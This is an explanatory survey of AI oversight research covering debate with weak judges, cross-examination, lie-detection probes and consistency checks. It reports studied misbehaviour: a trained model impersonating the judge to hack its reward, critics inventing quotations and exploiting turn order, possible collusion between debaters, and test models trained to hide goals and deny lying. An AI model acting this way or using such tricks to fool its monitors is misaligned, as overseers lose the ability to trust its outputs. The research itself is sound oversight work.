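Developers who train a model with an AI judge need the judge to label answers correctly, because each label becomes a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the quality of these labels on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. In each debate, a proposer solved the problem and defended its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Neither had to defend a position it thought was false. In the comparison, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

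They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
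|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objection against the problem. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as one more opinion. No pair had only a better critic or only a judge that tested objections, so the experiment doesn't show what effect either would have alone.

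Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The whole benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, so a developer who only needs a label could stop after one critique.

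The study covered only five pairs of critic and judge, and both members of each pair came from the same company. The discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, raised the possibility that a critic from the same company as the judge might miss the same errors. A rewritten version of the post by Elasky and colleagues adds mathematics problems and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

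### Letting the two AIs agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared debate with its own cooperative method on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative method, the models looked for the exact point where they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer.

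The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 62.1% of the time with cooperation and 49.2% with debate. They did better with cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, and the advantage was statistically clear in 8. With one pair of experts, however, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

Debate also did worse than a much simpler arrangement, in which two experts each made their case without replying to each other and the judges averaged 57.0%. Cooperation did slightly worse than always trusting the better expert in each pair, which would have averaged 64.6% but would require the judge to know which expert was better.

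The cooperative result depends mostly on the experts. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted the agreed answer nearly every time. This works if both experts honestly try to find the answer, as the study assumes. If a dishonest expert persuaded its partner, the judge would almost always accept their answer. Debate is meant to handle that case, so the experiment is a strong argument against making honest experts debate before a weak judge, but it provides little evidence about dishonest ones.

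### Training a model on debates

Early experiments in training models to debate still measured the judge's accuracy. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic did not significantly improve it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) raised it by about four percentage points by training a model to debate copies of itself. Their debaters argued for assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment could not show whether debate training leads a model to choose better answers itself.

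Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured exactly that at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. The debate version worked like this:

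1. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved a competition mathematics problem and wrote out the solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, wrote a short critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.
5. Training adjusted the model in both roles, while the judge stayed the same.

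The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model with the judge and no critic, and another directly on the correct answers:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

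Without a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily while Alice's rewards kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer and these tricks did not become common.

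The stability matters more than the two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop in time. The size of the gain is also less certain than the paper's 99.87% probability suggests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

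### Critics that exploit the judge

Adding Bob also meant that a second party could fool the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his critiques, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) report in a post accompanying the paper that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The published runs therefore penalised critiques above 50, 100 or 150 words. Training remained stable under all three limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

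Even under the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. One set of instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and capping its reply at fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice answer Bob made up for much of the damage. Rebuttals had no such benefit in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, whose critics had not been trained to win.

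Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, provided that Alice learns to write solutions that survive his attacks. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob, whom they compare to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. They are less comfortable with the word limit, since a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B on school competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to open with "the proposal appears correct" and then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, and ended between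 that of a model trained with the judge alone and that of one trained on the correct answers. Although the judge rejected most correct and incorrect solutions alike, it remained more likely to accept a correct one.

Several differences in design could explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within its reach already |
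| Length of a critique | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Critic's turns | One | Two in the version with the worst failures |
| Runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One random seed |

Problem difficulty may matter most. If nearly every solution is right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to report and has to invent others. Wells and colleagues blame the critic's reward and the fact that it speaks last, but Bob also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind runs, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues compared three word limits, and Wells and colleagues compared two turns with four, but neither group tested whether problem difficulty made the difference.

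Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training with less computation, by generating 50 solutions to a problem and favouring those that the judge scores highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's scores without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but favouring the most damaging critiques over ordinary ones made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

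These findings may be compatible. Selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces, whereas training can produce new tricks, such as impersonating the judge, that a fixed critic has never had to counter. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the group says stronger selection might reveal a benefit from better critics.

### Why the results conflict

Findings about judging disagree largely because the judges lacked different things. Khan and colleagues' AI judges started at 48% because they had not seen the story, and the debaters could supply verified pieces of it. Carro and colleagues' AI judges started between 72% and 93% from their own beliefs alone, so a debate could help only by correcting a mistaken belief or a faulty reasoning step, which is harder than supplying a missing fact.

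Debate can fail when the debaters are no more capable than the judge, because they have nothing to add, or when the judge is so much weaker that it can't tell a good objection from a bad one. The 2024 study by Kenton and Siegel's team found that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their AI judges, but they did not directly vary the gap in ability between debaters and judge, and they call this explanation tentative.

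People don't fit that pattern neatly. They were presumably the furthest behind the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments, yet they gained the most. They may have known little about the subjects and so had more to learn. Models may also be unfamiliar with weighing two opposing speeches, because developers train them mainly to answer questions. A company can't assume that an AI judge will respond to a debate as its staff would.

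The choice of baseline alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and the judge believes whatever it hears. If the AI argues for its own answer, the judge scores 70%. If researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time, the same judge scores 50%. A debate that brings the judge to 60% looks harmful against the first baseline and helpful against the second. Michael and colleagues assigned answers to represent the worst case of an AI that has learned to sound truthful. Elasky and colleagues let the AI choose, which is closer to how people use models today and gives a baseline that is harder for debate to beat.

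### Conditions that no experiment has covered

All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the results. Debate is intended for tasks that have no known answers, such as judging a research plan or a long legal contract. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find plausible but wrong arguments much harder to spot in such tasks than in mathematics.

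The debates were also too short to test the step-by-step narrowing the theory relies on. Most critics could read the entire solution or story and attack it directly. Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find, were unlikely to appear.

No study trained debaters against human judges. The people who reached 88% or 57.6% faced debaters that had never been rewarded for fooling them, while the AI judges in the training experiments faced debaters that had been trained against them thousands of times. It is unknown whether people would be harder to fool than AI judges if debaters were trained against them in the same way, and finding out would take far more human verdicts than any of these studies collected.

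The debaters were also trying to win. Kenton and colleagues instructed one debater, Alice, to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, and once wrote that it was supposed to be wrong, but training soon overrode the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. A model that had its own reasons to mislead might hide them better, or might cooperate with its opponent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides do their best to win, and that two misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge.

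Finally, the scores are averages over questions the researchers picked, whereas soundness has to hold whatever the prover does. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters argued for statements written for them. An AI that could choose its own false claim would look for one its particular judge was likely to believe.

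## Questioning a single model about its claims

Debate needs a second AI with a reason to expose the first one's lies. Often there is only one AI to ask, as in consultancy, where judges generally did worse than in debate. The questioner can still choose each question after hearing the previous answer, so the AI cannot prepare for all of them. Researchers tried this on people before trying it on models.

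### Unexpected questions at airports

Passengers who fly to the United States with an American airline have to answer security questions before they check in. Under the usual method, agents ask everyone the same questions and watch for suspicious signs such as sweating or fidgeting. In *Finding a needle in a haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) compared this with their own method, in which the agent holds a short conversation and tests what the passenger says.

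The trial ran for eight months at eight European airports (University of Wolverhampton, 2014). In an article for The Conversation, the two psychologists explain that they trained 97 security officers and gave 204 mock passengers a valid ticket and a false cover story a week before the flight. The mock passengers earned twice as much if they got through. The agents did not know which passengers were fake and met about 1,000 genuine passengers for every mock one. Agents who used the conversation method picked out 66% of the mock passengers, compared with less than 5% for those who looked for suspicious signs.

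Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014) describes a conversation in which an agent might begin by asking about the relatives a passenger plans to visit, then pick a detail from the reply and ask something that a truthful person would know. The questions differ for each passenger, so a liar cannot rehearse the answers, and mock passengers who went through several times did not get better at deceiving the agents. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent*, call these questions "unexpected tests of expected knowledge". The agent first puts the passenger at ease, then watches whether they become evasive when tested.

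Recordings of 120 genuine passengers show how different the two kinds of interview were, although both took about three minutes:

| Average per interview | Conversation | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the agent | 10 | 27 |
| Words from the passenger | 203 | 26 |
| Separate pieces of information | 18 | 1 |

Because so few of the passengers are liars, the method's usefulness depends heavily on how often agents flag honest people. If agents wrongly flagged even 1% of honest passengers, they would stop about 15 of them for every mock passenger they caught. Tim Levine, who studies deception, told Inside Science that airports should adopt the method immediately, as long as it did not cause more false alarms.

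The results may not carry over to AI models. A truthful traveller can draw on years of memories, whereas a liar has to make something up while the agent waits. A language model can produce a plausible false detail as quickly as a true one. It may also state a fact correctly but be unable to give any related details, so an honest model can fail a test that a truthful traveller would pass.

### Guesses, false beliefs and lies

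The mock passengers all knew that they were lying. A false answer from a model can have other causes, and questioning affects each of them differently:

- **Ignorance.** The model has no settled answer and produces a plausible guess. If somebody asks again in other words, it may guess differently.
- **Sincere error.** The model has learned something false. Its answers to related questions may well agree with the mistake.
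- **Lying.** The model gives a false answer although it has the right one available, and it can use what it knows to keep its story straight.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a false answer as a lie only if the same model answers the question correctly under ordinary instructions. This definition does not require an intention to deceive, which nobody knows how to establish in a model.

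### One model cross-examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, tested whether cross-examination can expose a language model's factual errors. One model, the examiner, questions another about a factual claim it has made. Both can be the same model with different instructions:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes some questions, which the other model answers.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
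3. The examiner rules that the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one case, a model had claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim. Examinations took six or seven questions on average. Many questions rephrased the claim or asked about something that had to be true if the claim was.

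Cohen and colleagues used four collections of factual questions. These are the results for GPT-3, which examined itself on 1,000 trivia questions after answering about 74% of them correctly:

| Test | Share of wrong claims rejected | Share of rejected claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 19.8% | 80.3% |
| Inviting the model to answer "I don't know" | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Rejecting answers to which the model gave a low probability | 84.4% | 39.6% |
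| Cross-examination without follow-up questions | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Cross-examination | 64.6% | 81.6% |
| Majority verdict of three cross-examinations | 72.1% | 83.1% |

Only asking the model whether it was sure left four out of five wrong claims undetected. Three cross-examinations caught most of the wrong claims and, judging from the figures, rejected only about 5% of the true ones.

The experiment provides less evidence on whether adapting the questions helps. Cohen and colleagues report that accuracy fell sharply without follow-up questions, but they compare that version with the majority verdict of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups did only slightly better than the version without them on three of the four collections. Much of the improvement may therefore come from repeating the examination.

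Cross-examination works less well on sincere errors. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model again said eight, with three edges meeting at each, which is true of a cube. In a sample of 96 examinations, the examined model gave at least one false supporting answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned many false facts that are consistent with one another.

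A question can still expose such an error if it draws on something the model has right. Suppose the model knows that an octahedron has eight triangular faces. Each edge belongs to two faces, so there must be 12 edges, and Euler's formula (corners − edges + faces = 2) then gives six corners. But the examiner has to think to ask about faces, and an examiner with the same false beliefs may see no reason to.

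### Questioning as an interactive proof

The examiner in *LM vs LM* uses its own judgment to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues give human questioners a score to decide this. The score starts at 1, and each check that the claim passes multiplies it. A failed check ends the review. The questioner accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the score has to reach 20.

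How much a pass is worth depends on how often the check catches a false claim and how reliably the person carries it out. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the lowest probability that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its overall chance of passing is then at most

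q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄. If q is 1/2 and c is 99%, q̄ is 0.505, so a pass almost doubles the score and five passes are enough.

The person may choose questions as they go, provided the limit q still holds for how they choose them, and the model may adapt its lies. If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so it never rises on average. Because the score starts at 1, it then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

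Several small checks can be safer than one thorough check that is hard to do. Suppose a person wants to confirm that one matrix is the product of two others. They can repeat the whole multiplication, or run five quick random tests that each miss a wrong product at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person would make a mistake in the full multiplication 6.2% of the time and in each quick test just under 1% of the time. The person could then accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time with the full multiplication, but at most 3.3% of the time with the five tests. However, a correct product is guaranteed to pass the five tests only 91.1% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the full multiplication.

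The error rates in that example are invented, and no people took part in the study. The guarantees apply only to what the researchers call an effective verifier, who can recognise a bad answer often enough before getting too tired to continue. Nobody has shown how often people meet that condition in free conversation.

### When the questioner is also a model

*Trust but Verify* tries the same kind of conversation with ordinary language models in both roles. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. A limit of 12 turns replaces human tiredness as the stopping point, and an answer still undecided by then counts as rejected. The method treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

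Zhang and colleagues sorted such conversations by whether the prover's first answer was right. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
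| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be due to chance, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku's lack of knowledge. A verifier that knows little about a subject can notice that one step does not follow from another, but it cannot tell that a confidently stated fact is false. Haiku may have challenged the answers it partly understood and accepted those it did not understand at all.

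*Trust but Verify* seems mistaken in describing this collapse as a warning sign that requires no answer key, because Zhang and colleagues point out that the comparison requires the correct answers. A user who has only the conversations would see Haiku accepting and rejecting answers as usual.

*Trust but Verify* also assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption in two more tests, where they told Sonnet the correct answer and instructed it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%) in the first test. In the second, Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, and Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), though the difference could be due to chance.

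These rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's own mistakes, but this does not mean lies are easier to catch, because Sonnet made its mistakes on questions it found hard, while it lied about all 198, including the easy ones. The tests also cover only two sets of instructions, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might do much better.

### Asking a model whether it lied

A model that has lied may stand by the lie when asked whether its answer was true. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did so under follow-up questions in more than 80% of cases, without being told to. The figure rose above 90% when the model was instructed to think through the lie privately first.

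The researchers therefore looked for signs of lying in the model's answers to questions unrelated to the lie. Their detector uses 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some concern lying in general, some are simple factual questions, and some are close to nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" After each question, the researchers reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, so that no answer could influence the next. A simple statistical classifier then estimates from the answers whether the model had lied.

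The questions never adapt to the answers, and the questioner does not need to know whether the original claim is true. The researchers trained the detector on GPT-3.5 alone, but it also worked on other models, models trained to lie, and lies that a model told while playing a salesperson. They say they do not fully understand why.

### How to know that a test model is lying

Testing a lie detector requires known lies. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but a model that has learned to lie in training is more worrying. To imitate this case, they train test models that have a secret and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that many of these models may not be lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe it, or it may learn to produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a detector that finds no lie is correct,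 but the test would count its result as a failure.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One behaves as if it knows the user is a woman. When it is asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons about the user's gender and uses the feminine form. When it is asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it should deny knowing, then does so.

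The researchers discarded answers where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had also trained the models on written reasoning, so the reasoning might be just a trained response. They therefore tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks where the hidden belief would matter but nobody mentioned it. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the intended gender in 78% of these tasks. An older test model meant to think the user was female had assumed a man 23% of the time.

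This approach is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a way of detecting its lie. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they can already detect somehow, and a detector's results on those may be a poor guide to how well it detects lies that researchers cannot otherwise detect.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

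Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first is a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated questions that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves. The next two are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The Apollo probe reads them while the model gives the suspect answer. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads them afterward, as the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?", so it can detect a lie even when the model answers no. The fourth detector is another model that reads the written reasoning.

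On instructed lies, all four tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where guessing scores 0.50:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
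| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

The failures seem to have different causes. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when the researchers gave an ordinary model written instructions to keep the gender secret, so its lower scores on the trained versions are probably due to the training. The other two detectors in the table did little better than guessing even on the instructed version, which suggests that they don't work on this kind of secret, however the model came to keep it.

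Part of the problem was also the threshold, the score above which an answer counts as a lie. Another measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is how often a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Both probes reached an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, where guessing gives 0.50. The Apollo probe therefore still picked up something about the lies, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations was wrong for them.

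### A larger collection of falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on some of the same test models. They trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood that the model should recognise. In most of these, an earlier part of the conversation shows what is true. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a yes or no answer that may be true or false.

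The researchers then asked eight test models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about hidden goals. Each model denied having the goal whether or not it had it, so the denial alone could not distinguish the two cases. The researchers removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "yes" with its score for "no". The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

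Comparing the probabilities the model itself gave to "no" and "yes" after the question about truthfulness was much simpler and worked about as well. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the researchers' most elaborate probe. Even when a model denies having lied, the probability it gives to a confession tends to be higher if it did lie. The improvement over Cooney and colleagues may therefore be due as much to how the question was asked as to the larger collection.

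Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model was not a real failure for the detector, because the model may not believe it has the goal when somebody only asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.93. This is reasonable evidence, but it also shows how hard it is to prove a lie detector wrong, because whenever the detector misses a supposed lie, its defenders can say that the model believed what it said.

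The researchers trained another test model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the honest ones. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of this goal. The researchers suggest that the model has a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would learn nothing about how it treats businesses.

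These methods also require access that most customers lack. A probe needs the model's activations, and the simpler comparison needs its probabilities. Someone who sees only the text can still use the original version of the unrelated-questions method, but Cooney and colleagues found that even the version with probabilities failed on lies that models had been trained to tell.

### Giving up a true answer

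Questioning can also make a model drop a correct answer if the model takes each challenge as a sign that its answer must be wrong. For example, a model that keeps a correct answer through any one challenge 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of keeping it through twelve.

In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 70 of the 153 correct first answers that GPT-5.4 gave as the prover on GPQA Diamond did not end in acceptance. That count includes both answers the prover abandoned and answers the verifier rejected, so it does not show which party was to blame. In about 45% of the sampled cases where the examiner in *LM vs LM* rejected a true claim, the examined model had undermined the claim by answering a supporting question falsely.

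Hollinsworth and colleagues more directly observed models abandoning their answers. They chose multiple-choice questions to which a model had given the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that an answer key gave a different answer. For each model, they collected between 197 and 601 questions on which it kept its answer in some attempts and switched to the hinted one in others. The original answers were not always correct, so these counts don't measure how often models abandoned correct answers. But they show that a model can give up an answer it would otherwise repeat every time, even when given no argument against it.

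A follow-up question can help distinguish this kind of surrender from an answer the model would have given anyway. The researchers asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" In all but the smaller models, both the probe and the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated the two cases almost perfectly.

*Trust but Verify* is more cautious and treats every changed answer as unreliable, even if the verifier eventually accepts it. This keeps a model from passing by giving whatever answer the verifier seems to favor. The rule cannot recover a correct first answer that the model has abandoned, so a user who sees the answer change still has to find out elsewhere which one was right.

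## Checking a model's answers against each other

A reviewer can sometimes prove that an AI has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose the reviewer asks the invoice-checking AI which bank line paid invoice 412, and it names line 88. In a separate conversation, the reviewer asks which invoice line 88 paid, and the AI says 530. If each payment settles one invoice, the reviewer knows without opening the bank statement that at least one answer is wrong. The conversations have to be separate because a model that sees its first answer can make its second answer match.

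Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea in a general form. The verifier needs a relation P between questions that forces a relation Q between their correct answers. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all questions x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

A football team can win the World Cup only if it survives the group stage, so its chance of surviving the group stage must be at least as high as its chance of winning the title. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the title and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those answers is wrong, though the check can't show which. Answers that pass the check could still be wrong.

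### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with chess programs, which play far better than any human who might check their moves. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the rating. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move it estimated Black's chance at 0%. Random sampling rarely finds such failures. A search that repeatedly adjusted positions to increase the discrepancy found up to nine times as many large ones.

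The language models of 2023 did much worse at forecasting. This table shows how often two of them broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A sports record never gets worse over time, and a running total never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
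| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the bad violations in the rewording test. The researchers also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. This cut its bad violations of the first rule to 2.9% but did not improve its results on rewording or Bayes' rule, so a model can learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general.

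In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact it had weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

### Betting against a forecaster

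Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and, in another conversation, gives a probability of 0.5 that the event won't happen. A trader treats these probabilities as prices and sells a bet on each outcome, where a winning bet pays 1. The trader collects 1.20 and pays out 1 whichever bet wins, so gains 0.20. This set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a trader can build one exactly when no single set of probabilities fits all the forecasts.

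The trader's profit can therefore serve as a score for inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, score forecasts by the largest profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked. The trader in the example staked two units, so the score is 0.1. This score also measures how far the forecasts are from consistent, because moving each by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, would remove the inconsistency.

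Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, assume a market whose prices move as the trader bets. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, their score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't score about 0.043. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, which is roughly the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The formula is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the first implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second puts that chance at 1%.

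To find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better on both measures, so a correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also the more accurate ones:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
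| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check requires the chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance that both happen. It may work better because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails this one, because 50% times 50% is 25%. The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues accept that they arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

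Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link between consistency and accuracy in 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in 14 separate conversations, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. However, the accuracy scores were close together, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

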